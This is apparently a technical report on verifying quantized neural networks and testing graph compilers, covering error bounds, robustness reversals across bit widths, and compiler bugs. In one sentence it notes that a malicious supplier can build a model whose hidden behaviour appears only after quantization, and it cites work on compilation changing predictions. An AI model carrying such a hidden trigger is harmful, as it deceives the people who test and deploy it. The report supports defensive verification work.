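Uniform quantization, the usual method, maps real numbers to evenly spaced levels. In the form that Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) give in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, one formula turns a real value v into an integer q, and another turns q back into an approximate value v':

```
q  = clip(round(v / s) + z)
v' = s × (q − z)
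```

The scale s is the distance between neighbouring levels, and the zero point z is the integer that stands for the value 0. Rounding picks the nearest level. Clipping, also called clamping, replaces any integer outside the available range with the nearest end of that range.

A signed 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127. With scale s = 0.01 and zero point z = 0, a weight of 0.504 becomes 50, which stands for 0.50. The largest value these settings can represent is 1.27, so a weight of 1.6 is clipped to 1.27. Rounding moves a value by at most half a step, but clipping can move it by any amount. A larger scale reduces clipping but makes rounding coarser.

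The zero point helps when the values lie mostly on one side of zero. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative results with 0, so their neurons never output negative values. Half of the signed 8-bit range would then go unused with z = 0, whereas with z = −128 the whole range covers the values from 0 to 2.55.

Developers can quantize a network after training, without changing how they train it. In quantization-aware training, they simulate the rounding during training so the weights can adjust to it, which often preserves more accuracy at low precision. But training improves a network's performance on examples without guaranteeing any limit on its error for other inputs.

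Some developers quantize only the weights. In a fully quantized network, each layer also rounds and clips its results before passing them on, so new errors enter at every layer. For a tiny example network and a small range of inputs, Zhang and colleagues calculated a maximum error of 0.044 with quantized weights alone and 0.067 with full quantization.

### A small score that changes sign

Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when its score is positive. It has three inputs, all equal to 1, so the score is the sum of the weights:

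| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.504 | 0.504 | −1.006 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Rounded to steps of 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.01 | −0.01 | No |

The quantizer worked correctly, since it moved every weight to the nearest level. Each weight fell by only 0.004, but the three changes added up to 0.012, six times the original score. Rounding errors often partly cancel, but developers cannot rely on this.

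CompCert's theorem would be the wrong standard here. Almost every quantized network fails a test of exact equality with the original, including the ones that work well. Developers need a bound on the change instead, and for this classifier the bound is easy to calculate. Rounding to steps of s moves each weight by at most s/2. With n weights and inputs no larger than X, the score therefore changes by at most

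n × X × s / 2.

In the example, the bound is 3 × 1 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.015. The score of 0.002 is well below that, so the answer might flip. With steps of 0.001, the bound falls to 0.0015, which is less than the score, so the answer cannot flip.

Engineers can also use the formula in reverse, choosing a number format that guarantees a required accuracy. Szász and colleagues cite Lohar and colleagues (2023) as an example of quantization with a bounded rounding error. However, a worst-case bound can require many bits. Protecting a score of 0.002 from the rounding of 1,000 weights between −1 and 1 would require steps smaller than 0.000004, which takes about 19 bits per weight. Most of those bits would be needed only for the unlikely case in which nearly all the errors push the score in the same direction.

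### Carrying a proof over to the quantized network

A bound for a network with several layers has to account for the effect of later weights on earlier errors. Zhang and colleagues define the goal as follows. Let N be the original network, N' the quantized one, and R a set of inputs. The quantized network has an error bound of ε on R if

for every x in R, |N'(x) − N(x)| < ε,

where the inequality holds for each output.

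Such a bound can extend a robustness proof from N to N'. Suppose a verifier has proved that, for every input in R, N scores the correct label at least m higher than any other label. Quantization can lower the correct label's score by less than ε and raise another label's score by less than ε, so the margin in N' is greater than m − 2ε. If m is at least 2ε, N' gives the correct label everywhere in R.

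For example, if the margin is 1.0 and the error bound is 0.3, the quantized network keeps a margin of more than 0.4. With an error bound of 0.6, this argument cannot show that the quantized network is robust, although it might be. The argument also needs a bound on every score. For classification, Zhang and colleagues bound only the score of the label that the original network chose, so a user would have to repeat the analysis for the other labels.

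This route lets engineers keep their existing analysis. It also avoids part of the gap between real and machine arithmetic that Szász and colleagues identified, because the bound compares the mathematical network with the integer network the chip is meant to run.

### More bits are not always safer

A property that holds at 8 bits may fail at 9, because adding a bit can move a rounded value up or down. With ties rounded up, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one bit after the binary point, to 1/4 with two, and to 3/8 with three. A classifier that outputs "yes" for values above 0.3 would therefore output "yes" with one bit, "no" with two, and "yes" again with three.

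Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, built a small network whose robustness can appear or disappear as fractional bits are added. It has one input, four hidden neurons and two outputs. One fractional bit is enough to represent its weights exactly, so the differences in robustness come only from rounding intermediate results. Around one input, the network is robust with one or three fractional bits, but with two an attacker can change its answer. Around another input, only the version with two fractional bits is robust.

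They then tested a classifier of handwritten digits with 890 neurons. For each image, they asked whether any change of one or two grey levels per pixel, out of 256, could produce a wrong label. They checked the original network with Reluplex, a verifier for networks over the real numbers, and the quantized ones with an SMT solver that followed the integer arithmetic bit by bit. All the checks finished for 244 images:

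| Version | Accuracy | Robust | Original robust, quantized not | Quantized robust, original not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 bits | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 bits | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 bits | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 bits | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Original | 94.7% | 91.4% | | |

At 6 bits, a proof about the original network would have been wrong about the quantized one for a quarter of the images. Much of that quarter probably consists of images that the 6-bit network misclassified even without an attack, since its accuracy was only 73.4%. An ordinary accuracy test would have revealed that problem. The 7-bit and 8-bit versions are more worrying because their accuracy was within three percentage points of the original's.

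Networks with more bits still tend to be more robust. But Giacobbe and colleagues found some images for which the 7-bit network was robust and the 9-bit and 10-bit networks were not. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) reports similar reversals for some safety properties on two small benchmarks. The paper suggests that these properties were already close to failing, so any small change in the implementation could make them hold or fail.

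That explanation fits the worked example, whose score of 0.002 was almost zero. It also suggests that a developer who knows a property holds by a wide margin has less reason to worry about the exact number of bits.

### Computing the error bound

A simple way to bound the difference between two networks is to calculate the range of each one's output and subtract, but the resulting bound is usually loose. Suppose the original score ranges from 0 to 10 over some set of inputs, and the quantized score is always exactly 0.1 higher. Subtracting the ranges shows only that the difference lies between −9.9 and 10.1.

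Paulsen and colleagues had therefore developed methods that follow the difference itself from layer to layer. Their methods could handle quantized weights but not rounding between layers. Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to fully quantized networks in their tool QEBVerif, which works in two stages:

1. A fast analysis calculates a range for the difference at each neuron, allowing half a step for every rounding. If the range at the output lies within ε, the bound is proved.
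2. Otherwise, the tool writes both networks as equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then either proves the bound or finds an input that breaks it.

The researchers tested the full method on a network for aircraft collision avoidance and on four networks that classify digits, at precisions from 4 to 10 bits. The collision-avoidance network belongs to ACAS Xu, a family of small networks often used as a benchmark. Each has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The fast stage alone settled about 60% of the tasks, and the full method settled about 89% within an hour each.

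The method became much less effective as networks grew. Zhang and colleagues ran only the fast stage on their largest digit classifier, which has 4,890 neurons and about four million weights. That stage took around five minutes per task and proved 1 of 150 tasks at 4 bits and 27 of 150 at 8 bits. The fast stage overestimates the error, so the error may still have been small in the tasks it failed to prove.

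Debbas and colleagues use zonotopes, geometric shapes that represent how several values depend on the same unknown quantities. Rounding and clipping turn a neuron's response into a staircase with flat ends. They enclose the whole staircase in a single sloping band, which adds only one unknown per neuron. Earlier methods could have enclosed rounding and clipping separately, but that would have added an unknown for each operation and given a looser result. Debbas and colleagues also add constraints to exclude the parts of the band that no output can reach.

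They compared this with the fast stage of QEBVerif on ten ACAS Xu networks. For the smallest set of inputs, their average error range was 1.4 wide, against 8.5 for QEBVerif. For the largest set, QEBVerif did better, with an average width of 435 against about 706. The advantage also depended on precision, and at 10 bits QEBVerif was already slightly better on the second-smallest set. They did not compare their method with QEBVerif's slower, exact stage.

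These numbers are less encouraging for proof transfer. An error range 1.4 wide must reach at least 0.7 from zero, which is more than the error bounds of 0.05 to 0.4 that Zhang and colleagues tested on the same kind of network. Error ranges hundreds of units wide are correct but practically useless. The method may still be useful for screening because it is fast. Each analysis took less than a second on an ordinary computer, and a version without the extra constraints took a few milliseconds.

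Other methods give up certainty. *SimCert* (2026) describes probabilistic certificates that a compressed network behaves like the original. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) notes that these certificates cover both quantization and pruning, which removes parts of a network. A probabilistic certificate might suit a photo search, but it is weak evidence for a weapon's "never" requirements, because an adversary could look for the rare cases it leaves out.

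### Verifying the quantized network directly

Developers can avoid the comparison by quantizing first and verifying the result. The proof is then about the integers that the chip will use, so the original network no longer matters. Integer arithmetic also helps because the order of additions does not affect the result as long as no sum overflows, whereas in floating-point arithmetic it can.

Giacobbe and colleagues used this freedom to speed up their solver. Hardware adds a neuron's weighted inputs one after another, which gives the solver a long chain of dependent steps. They repeatedly split each sum in half, which produces the same answer with much shorter chains. The median time for one image at 6 bits fell from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes.

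Even so, the time roughly doubled with each additional bit and reached almost nine hours per image at 10 bits. For a larger classifier with 2,238 neurons, they proved robustness for 99% of the images tested at 6 bits, but every check at 7 bits or more ran out of time. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić's *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020) made such checks several orders of magnitude faster than they were with existing tools.

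The same work proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the properties are written in bit-vector logic, which can refer to individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may need an enormous amount of time. Verification over the real numbers is NP-complete for the usual linear properties. Computer scientists generally believe NP-complete problems are easier than the hardest problems in PSPACE, so the result seemed to show that quantization makes verification harder.

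Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that this reading is wrong. If the network is already quantized, verification is NP-complete for both linear and bit-vector properties. A counterexample is an input whose numbers need no more bits than the network's weights, so anyone can check it quickly by running the network, although finding one may take a very long time.

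In the harder case, the problem consists of a full-precision network and a separate instruction to use a certain number of bits. Writing "1,000,000 bits" takes seven digits, but a counterexample would need a million bits for each number. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the bit-vector properties, but their own results show that it requires both these properties and a separately stated bit width. With only one of the two, the problem remains NP-complete.

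| What the verifier receives | Linear properties | Bit-vector properties |
|---|---|---|
| Network over exact fractions | NP-complete | |
| Network already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Full-precision network plus a fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Full-precision network plus any floating-point format | NP-complete | At least PSPACE-hard; exact difficulty unknown |

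A network for an 8-bit chip falls under the easier result. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantized networks are feasible, and that the worst-case difficulty would grow no faster than it does for existing tools. This is a fair argument against verifying the unquantized network merely for convenience. Large networks remain hard to verify, because NP-complete problems can take exponential time, and the measured times show that this matters for networks of only a few hundred neurons.

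The proof must also use the same arithmetic as the chip, because a proof under one rounding rule does not automatically apply to a chip that follows another. Debbas and colleagues round to the nearest integer, choosing the even one when two are equally close. Giacobbe and colleagues say that their networks round towards zero, but their formula for the solver uses a shift that rounds down, so −0.5 becomes −1 instead of 0. This difference could change a neuron's output, and their results show that small rounding differences can decide whether a network is robust.

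Moving the network into the verifier also requires a translation. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) describes preparing a small 8-bit graph neural network for the model checker ESBMC. PyTorch stores each quantized weight matrix with rows for outputs and columns for inputs, but the verification task needed the opposite layout, so the researchers had to transpose the matrices first. If someone forgot this step with a square matrix, the dimensions would still fit, and the checker could analyse a different network without reporting an error.

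The largest networks in these experiments are small by current standards:

| Work | What the method establishes | Largest network |
|---|---|---|
| Giacobbe and colleagues | Robustness of the quantized network | 890 neurons at up to 10 bits; 2,238 at 6 bits |
| Zhang and colleagues, both stages | Error bound | 1,818 neurons |
| Zhang and colleagues, fast stage only | Error bound, with many tasks unresolved | 4,890 neurons |
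| Debbas and colleagues | Error bound | ACAS Xu, 310 neurons including inputs and outputs |
| *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* | Properties of a quantized graph network | One layer with hidden dimension 5, set up as a verification task |

A controller with a few simple sensor inputs might use a network of this size. Image and sonar classifiers are usually much larger, and large language models have billions of weights. Developers have to rely mainly on testing for these larger networks.

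### Changes that average accuracy hides

Developers commonly judge a quantized network by its accuracy on a test set, which can stay the same even when individual answers change. The robustness figures for the digit classifier show this on a small scale. The original network and the 10-bit version were both robust on 91.4% of the images, but the 10-bit version had lost robustness on one image and gained it on another. Dutta and others described the equivalent effect in compressed language models in 2024, calling the changed answers "flips".

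One flip in each direction among 244 images is a small effect that many users could ignore. Whether a weapon program could ignore it would depend on which inputs flipped. Overall scores do not show this, so testers need to compare the two networks' outputs input by input.

Quantization can also affect a property that the accuracy test does not measure. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics marks from personal information, including gender. They then calculated the largest possible difference between the predictions for two students who were identical except for gender:

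| Precision | Largest gap due to gender, in marks | Average error in marks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 22 | 4.46 |
| 7 bits | 17 | 4.14 |
| 8 bits | 16 | 4.37 |
| 9 bits | 15 | 4.38 |
| 10 bits | 15 | 4.59 |

A developer looking only at average error would prefer the 6-bit network to the 10-bit one, although the 6-bit network's worst gap is almost 50% larger. The average error was lowest at 7 bits, perhaps because Giacobbe and colleagues had trained the network for 7-bit quantization. That training did not prevent the gap from growing, probably because it did not penalize the gap.

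Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern for robustness. Their smallest digit classifier was 96.4% accurate at 4 bits and 96.8% accurate at 8 bits. As they allowed larger changes to the images, the 8-bit version stayed robust and its quantization error hardly grew, while the 4-bit version became steadily less robust. They tested 30 images at three sizes of change, so the evidence of a link between quantization error and robustness is only suggestive.

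Reducing precision does not always do damage. Giacobbe and colleagues measured the same robustness at 9 bits as in the original classifier, and the gender gap was no larger at 9 bits than at 10. These results are a reason to measure each property that matters at the chosen precision. For a language model, that would include safety behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests, because a general accuracy test may contain few or no such requests.

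Another reason to examine the quantized network is that a malicious supplier can build a model whose hidden behaviour appears only after quantization.

### The cost of testing the final version

The obvious response is to run the complete test programme on the quantized network. This gives direct evidence about the version that will be deployed, and it works for networks of any size. Results for the original network cannot replace these tests unless there is a bound on how far the two networks' outputs can differ.

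Searching for attacks is a common way to test robustness, but it can become less dependable at low precision. Many search methods use the network's gradient to find the direction in which changing the input most increases the error. Rounding turns a smooth response into steps, so a small change in the input may not change the output. Giacobbe and colleagues compared one such method, adapted for quantized networks, with their exact results. It missed none of the images that an attacker could exploit at 10 bits but about a tenth of them at 7 bits, so a tester could overestimate the robustness of a 7-bit network.

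Every change of settings also creates a new network to test. Developers may try several precisions, or give sensitive layers more bits than the rest. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* points out that verifying one compiled network cannot by itself establish a limit for a whole family of quantization choices. Robustness does not change steadily with the number of bits, so tests at 7 and 9 bits do not establish how robust the network is at 8.

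A project that retrains its model often must repeat this work each time. It can limit the work by fixing the quantization settings early and developing the test programme around them, although this leaves less freedom to optimize later. The final tests must also come after any precision changes the compiler makes, since these can alter the network again after the developers believe quantization is complete.

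## Graph compilers for neural networks: rewrites, bugs and proofs

A graph compiler takes a network's computation graph, usually after export and quantization, and produces kernels for a particular chip. Most of its changes depend on algebra that is exact for real numbers but only approximate in floating point, the limited-precision arithmetic that chips mostly use. Developers therefore accept small differences between the outputs of the original and compiled networks, and rely mainly on tests to catch larger ones.

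### From graph to kernels

TVM is an open-source compiler for many kinds of chips. XLA, which Google started, compiles networks from TensorFlow, JAX and PyTorch. It was the compiler behind a 2025 fault in Anthropic's served models. TensorRT is NVIDIA's closed-source compiler for its own GPUs. PyTorch's built-in compiler, torch.compile, uses a component called Inductor to generate kernels. ONNX Runtime optimizes an ONNX graph before running it.

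By default, torch.compile translates a function when the program first calls it. The Air Force's ban on just-in-time compilation would rule this out in nuclear weapon software. The other compilers can do most of their work before deployment.

The details vary, but a typical compiler goes through these steps:

1. It imports the graph, often from an ONNX file, into its own internal format.
2. It folds constants, which means calculating in advance any part of the graph whose inputs it already knows.
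3. It rewrites groups of operations into cheaper equivalents and fuses operations that can share a kernel.
4. It changes the data layout, the order in which numbers sit in memory. A batch of images has four axes: image, channel, row and column. TVM can pack the channels in groups of four so that a processor can handle four values with one instruction.
5. It selects a ready-made kernel for each remaining operation or generates new code.

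Liu, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *NNSmith*, call the import step "conversion" and the later graph and code optimizations "transformation". According to the paper, ONNX Runtime has more than 130 optimization files, each aimed at particular patterns of operations. TVM's fusion works from general properties of an operation, such as whether it combines many values into one. A reviewer would have fewer rules to check in TVM than in ONNX Runtime, but they would be more abstract.

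### Folding batch normalization into a convolution

A convolution slides a small grid of weights across an image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias. Many networks follow this with batch normalization, which rescales the result using statistics collected during training. Those statistics are fixed after training, so a compiler can merge the two operations. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* mentions this as one of the ways TensorRT combines weights.

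For one position and one output channel, let x be the inputs, w the weights and b the bias. The convolution computes

y = w·x + b

and batch normalization then computes

z = γ(y − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are the stored mean and variance, γ and β are values learned in training, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Writing a for γ / √(σ² + ε) and substituting the first equation into the second gives

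z = a(w·x + b − μ) + β = (aw)·x + [a(b − μ) + β].

This is another convolution, with weights w' = aw and bias b' = a(b − μ) + β. The compiler calculates these once, stores them and deletes the batch normalization. Over the real numbers, the two versions give the same output for every input.

If batch normalization comes before a convolution that pads the image with zeros, the same merger fails at the edges. The zeros are added after normalization, so they don't receive its constant shift, but the merged bias is calculated as if they did. A compiler has to check for this, and many rewrite rules have similar preconditions.

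Floating point breaks the equality even when the preconditions hold. Imagine a machine that keeps three significant digits after every calculation, with x = 3.2, w = 1.25, b = 0.5, μ = 1.5, a = 1.17 and β = 2:

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original: convolution | 1.25 × 3.2 + 0.5 | 4.50 |
| Original: batch normalization | 1.17 × (4.50 − 1.5) + 2 | 5.51 |
| Folded: new weight | 1.17 × 1.25 = 1.4625 | 1.46 |
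| Folded: new bias | 1.17 × (0.5 − 1.5) + 2 | 0.83 |
| Folded: convolution | 1.46 × 3.2 + 0.83, with the product rounded to 4.67 | 5.50 |

The exact answer is 5.51. Folding lost accuracy here because the machine had to round the new weight. Folding can also improve accuracy. For a weight of 1.25, a scale of 8, an input of 0.815 and no constants, the original gives 8.16 and the folded version gives the exact answer, 8.15. In both cases, the folded network computes a slightly different function from the original.

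Real chips usually keep more digits, so the differences are smaller. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, compiled three image classifiers with torch.compile, TVM and ONNX Runtime, on a CPU and a GPU. They gave each compiled network 100 test images. The scores differed from the original network's in all 18 combinations, by at most about one part in a million, but every label stayed the same.

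Chen and colleagues distinguish three standards a compiler might meet: identical scores for every input, the same label for every input, and the same label for every input in a sample. The compilers failed the first standard and met the third. Users care about the second, but nobody can test it exhaustively. Even if compilation changed the label on 3% of inputs, a random sample of 100 would show no change about one time in twenty. The tiny differences in scores suggest a much lower rate for ordinary images, but a tiny difference can change the label of an input whose top two scores are nearly tied.

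Chen and colleagues surveyed 100 popular public models and found that compilation could change the predictions of 31. They concluded that an official, unmodified compiler can unintentionally create security risks.

### Why two TensorRT builds can differ

TensorRT usually has several implementations of the same layer, which NVIDIA calls tactics. During a build, it times them on the target GPU and keeps the fastest. When two tactics take almost the same time, other work on the GPU or a change in its clock speed can determine which one is chosen, so the next build of the same network may contain different kernels.

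Different tactics may add numbers in different orders or use different algorithms. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* states that separate builds will typically not give bit-identical results. NVIDIA describes the effect on the final result as usually very small, but its *Optimizing TensorRT Performance* says that if a model's accuracy changes between two builds, a bad tactic may be the cause.

Precision used to add to the uncertainty. NVIDIA's *Precision Control*, in its edition for version 11.0, stated that two implementations could "even run at different precisions". Since that version, a model must specify the precision of every tensor (an array of numbers with any number of axes). This helps a developer who has analysed a quantized network, because TensorRT should then keep the chosen formats. One exception is a setting that lets layers declared as 32-bit use TF32, a format with fewer digits,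 for their multiplications. NVIDIA's performance guide still describes a default under which TensorRT picks the fastest precision, so developers should check how their own version behaves.

NVIDIA offers several ways to make builds more repeatable:

| Measure | Effect | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the GPU's clock speed | Removes one source of timing noise | Close contests can still go either way |
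| Average more timing runs than the default minimum of four | Reduces the effect of noise | Slows the build and gives no guarantee |
| Reuse a timing cache, a file of earlier measurements | Selects the same tactics for the same network and settings | Covers only common layer types and is specific to the GPU and software versions |
| Edit the timing cache | Assigns one chosen tactic to a layer | Developers must choose, store and protect the assignments |

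Not all of NVIDIA's products have these controls. NVIDIA's *TensorRT-RTX 1.3 Release Notes* state that the timing cache is deprecated and has no effect in TensorRT-RTX, a separate product.

Once TensorRT has compiled a network into an "engine", the kernels stay fixed. The same input in the same environment then gives the same output, except in layers that generate random numbers and some that write several values to the same place. However, NVIDIA warns that the output for an image may change with its position in a batch or with the other images in the batch. An optional setting guarantees that certain layers treat every item in a batch identically, but it may slow the network down.

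Timed selection would interfere with the Air Force's method of recompiling and comparing. If independent reviewers built their own engine with default settings, a mismatch would be normal and therefore weak evidence of tampering. They could use the developer's timing cache, but they would have to review it too, because it influences which code ends up in the product. Even then, NVIDIA promises the same tactics but not an identical file.

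Another approach is to build one engine, test it thoroughly and copy it to every device. This avoids comparing builds, but it works only if the devices have the same hardware and software, because by default a TensorRT engine is tied to both. The engine file also needs protection because it contains executable code. NVIDIA equates loading an engine from an untrusted source with running untrusted native code, and recommends building engines on a trusted machine and sending them over a signed, integrity-checked channel.

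For vehicles, NVIDIA has a separate safety runtime that works only on its DriveOS 7.x operating system. *Migrating Safety Runtime Code from TensorRT 10.x to 11.x* explains that TensorRT used to check a network against a fixed list of permitted features before building it. The newer version applies the safety restrictions during the build and reports any layer that fails them. NVIDIA also supplies a tool for checking kernels. Restricting features leaves fewer kernels to examine but does not prove that those kernels are correct.

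### Random testing of whole networks

In 2021, Shen and others classified bugs in the graph compilers TVM, Glow and nGraph. According to the summary in *Deep Learning Library Testing* (Zhang and Jiang, 2024), crashes and wrong code were the most common symptoms, and the stages that transform the compiler's internal graph had the most bugs. Shen and others used these findings to design TVMfuzz, a tool for testing TVM.

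A study of reported bugs over-represents the ones that users notice. A crash is obvious, but a user may blame a slightly worse prediction on the model rather than the compiler. Random testing avoids some of this bias because it compares outputs directly, much as testing with Csmith does for C compilers.

Liu and colleagues built NNSmith, a random tester for graph compilers. Most random combinations of operations are invalid, a problem that a tester of C compilers does not have to deal with. For example, two matrices can be multiplied only if their dimensions match. NNSmith therefore adds one operation at a time and uses an SMT solver to choose compatible shapes.

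The other problem is that random networks often produce infinities or "not a number" results, which make comparison meaningless. Liu and colleagues found such values in 56.8% of random 20-operation networks with PyTorch's default weights. NNSmith follows the network's gradient to search for weights and inputs that avoid these values, and finds them for 98% of networks. It then compares the compiled network's output with that of a reference version.

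In seven months, NNSmith found 72 new bugs: 40 in TVM, 12 in ONNX Runtime, 10 in TensorRT and 10 in PyTorch's ONNX exporter. Developers had confirmed 58 and fixed 51 when the paper appeared.

| Stage | Bugs | Crashes | Silent wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | 23 | 18 | 5 |
| Transformation | 43 | 34 | 9 |
| Unclassified | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 72 | 55 | 17 |

About 24% of the bugs gave wrong results without any error message. These bugs matter most for a deployed network, because a crash during compilation stops the network from being deployed. Crashes are still a nuisance to developers, and at least one type of bug that NNSmith found had blocked models in production.

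One silent bug in TVM came from a wrong rule for whole-number arithmetic. TVM simplified

⌊(x mod y) / i⌋ × i mod z

to (x mod y) mod z, as if dividing by i and multiplying by i always cancelled out. But the division rounds down. If x mod y is 5, i is 2 and z is 10, the original expression gives 4 and the simplified one gives 5. No floating-point rounding is involved, so this is a miscompilation by any standard.

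Another bug involved a correct rule that ONNX Runtime applied in the wrong place. If s and t are single numbers and A and B are matrices, then (sA)(tB) = (st)(AB), which saves work by scaling only once. When B had one row and one column, ONNX Runtime could treat B as the single number and t as the matrix, which led to an invalid multiplication and a crash. A proof of the equation would not have revealed this bug, because the error was in matching the rule's variables to parts of the graph.

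Testing single operations would also miss most transformation bugs, since 86% of those NNSmith found needed at least two operations together. NNSmith itself reached only about 18% of the branches in ONNX Runtime and TVM in four hours. Some of the unreached code, such as debugging code, has nothing to do with translating networks, but the 72 bugs NNSmith found are clearly not all there are.

### Faults in conversion

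An exchange format such as ONNX has its own definition of each operation, and the exporter and the importer must both follow it. These definitions can change between ONNX versions. A mistake in export or import gives the compiler the wrong network to optimize, and even correct rewrites will preserve the error.

PyTorch's exporter made such a mistake with the logarithm of a single number, declaring the output to be a list with one element, which is a different type of tensor. After Liu and colleagues reported this, PyTorch's developers found 37 similar bugs. The total of 72 includes only the originally reported bug, so there can be more affected operations than reports.

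In another case, PyTorch exported an operation that limits values to a range, but gave it an integer type that ONNX version 11 does not allow for that operation. Most compilers would reject the file. TensorRT accepted it, misinterpreted the operation's settings and produced wrong outputs. A strict check in either program would have prevented the error.

*Effective Random Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2023) describes further mismatches between versions. TVM implemented Squeeze, which removes axes of length one, incorrectly because its definition differs between ONNX versions. A compiler from the chip maker SophGo misread several operations, including Split and Unsqueeze, because it supported only an older version of ONNX.

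Developers can catch many of these faults by running the exported file and the original network on the same inputs before compiling. This also makes diagnosis easier, because a difference at that point cannot come from a later optimization. But the comparison covers only the inputs they try, and it may miss an error in how the compiler interprets the file if the program that runs the file misinterprets it in the same way.

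### Recent bugs and disagreements over what is wrong

Graph compilers still contained such faults in 2026. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) presents a tester called Reprise, which found 25 distinct bugs in TVM, PyTorch and ONNX Runtime. Fifteen were crashes and ten were miscompilations. Developers fixed seven, acknowledged another twelve, declined one and had not yet responded to the other five.

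| Compiler | Bugs found by Reprise | Where they were |
|---|---|---|
| TVM | 8 | 6 in GPU scheduling and GPU code generation |
| PyTorch | 11 | 9 in Inductor, 2 not yet located |
| ONNX Runtime | 6 | All in the optimizer, 4 of them in GPU-specific passes |

Silent errors made up 40% of the bugs found, compared with 24% for NNSmith. The results suggest that silent errors remain a substantial part of what random testing finds, and that many faults lie close to the hardware. The higher share does not show that compilers have become less trustworthy, because the two testers generate different networks and cover different tools.

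An example from Reprise shows how hard it can be to define an error. A test program applied softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive fractions that add up to 1, then added up the fractions and rounded the total down to a whole number. torch.compile replaced the sum with the constant 1.0, which is correct over the real numbers. In floating point, however, the fractions may add up to slightly less than 1, which rounds down to 0. This is presumably why the optimized program's answer of 1 counted as wrong.

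Liu and colleagues treated a very similar case as a false alarm. A sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a large input, the reference program returned a value just below 1, which rounded down to 0, while the optimized program returned exactly 1, which stayed 1. They considered the optimization valid and filtered out this pattern.

Both definitions are defensible. If the network is defined as a mathematical function over the real numbers, the compiler's result of 1 for the softmax sum is correct and the uncompiled program was wrong. If it is defined as the program that developers tested, the compiler changed its behaviour. The second definition is more useful for a safety case because the developers' test results apply to that program.

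The same issue affects tolerances, because the mathematics of a network does not specify how much rounding error a compiler may introduce. NNSmith allows fairly large differences between outputs to avoid reporting ordinary rounding as a bug, so it may miss faults with small effects. A stricter limit would produce more false alarms.

### Proving XLA's rewrite rules

XLA's developers test their rewrite rules one at a time and deliberately keep many of them narrow. For example, one rule merges a step that pads an image with zeros into the convolution that follows, but only in simple cases. In a source code comment, the developers say they refuse to think about the general case.

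In *TensorRight*, Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025) developed a program that proves such rules automatically and used it to confirm a general version of the padding rule. A convolution can also dilate its input, placing neighbouring values d places apart, which spreads out any zeros added beforehand. With d = 2, three zeros at the edge take up six places, so if the convolution adds one zero of its own, the merged padding must be seven. In general, the new edge padding is the convolution's own padding plus d times the earlier padding, so simply adding the two paddings works only when d = 1.

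#### From a few axes to any number

A tensor's rank is its number of axes. A list of numbers has rank 1 and a table has rank 2. XLA's rules should generally work for every rank and every axis length, so checking a few examples is not enough.

Arora and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that holds for lists but not for tables. One side of the rule keeps the first half of the elements along every axis, rounding up, and the other keeps every second element along every axis. Both sides then set to zero every element whose position is at least 1 along every axis, counting from 0. In a list, only the element at position 0 keeps its value, so the results agree. In a table with three rows and three columns, the first row of the result contains elements 0 and 1 of the original first row on one side, and elements 0 and 2 on the other. The zeroing step doesn't change this row because its row number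 is 0, so the results can differ.

TensorRight handles axis lengths by leaving them as unknown whole numbers for an SMT solver. For rank, it uses a theorem that limits how many cases the solver must check. The idea is easiest to see for a rule that merges two rounds of zero padding into one. Whether an output element is zero depends on two conditions:

- on every axis, the position lies beyond the outer padding;
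- on every axis, the position lies beyond both rounds of padding.

Suppose that the two sides of the rule disagree somewhere in a tensor with three or more axes. If a condition is false there, at least one axis makes it false, and the condition stays false as long as that axis is kept. If a condition is true, it stays true after any axis is removed. Keeping both conditions unchanged therefore requires at most two axes, and removing the rest leaves a disagreement at rank 2. If the solver proves that there is no disagreement at ranks 1 and 2, there can be none at any rank.

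A more complicated rule may read the same tensor at several positions. Two different positions must stay different when axes disappear, and keeping one axis on which they differ is enough. For a rule with m conditions and n reads of one tensor, the highest rank to check is therefore

m + n(n − 1)/2,

or 1 if the formula gives zero. When a rule involves several tensors or several groups of axes, TensorRight adds the reads for each tensor and repeats the calculation for each group. The limit is often higher than necessary, but the extra checks are cheap. For 110 of the rules that Arora and colleagues proved, a single case was sufficient.

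#### What the proofs cover

Arora and colleagues examined all 175 rules in XLA's algebraic simplifier, which XLA runs on every program. They could express 121 and proved 115, or 66% of the total. Of the proofs, 108 took less than a second each, and the slowest took about 23 seconds.

| Type of rule | In XLA | Expressed | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic on each element | 56 | 46 | 45 |
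| Advanced functions, such as powers | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Operations that combine many elements, such as sums | 22 | 20 | 17 |
| Operations that depend on memory layout | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Other changes of size or shape | 58 | 54 | 52 |
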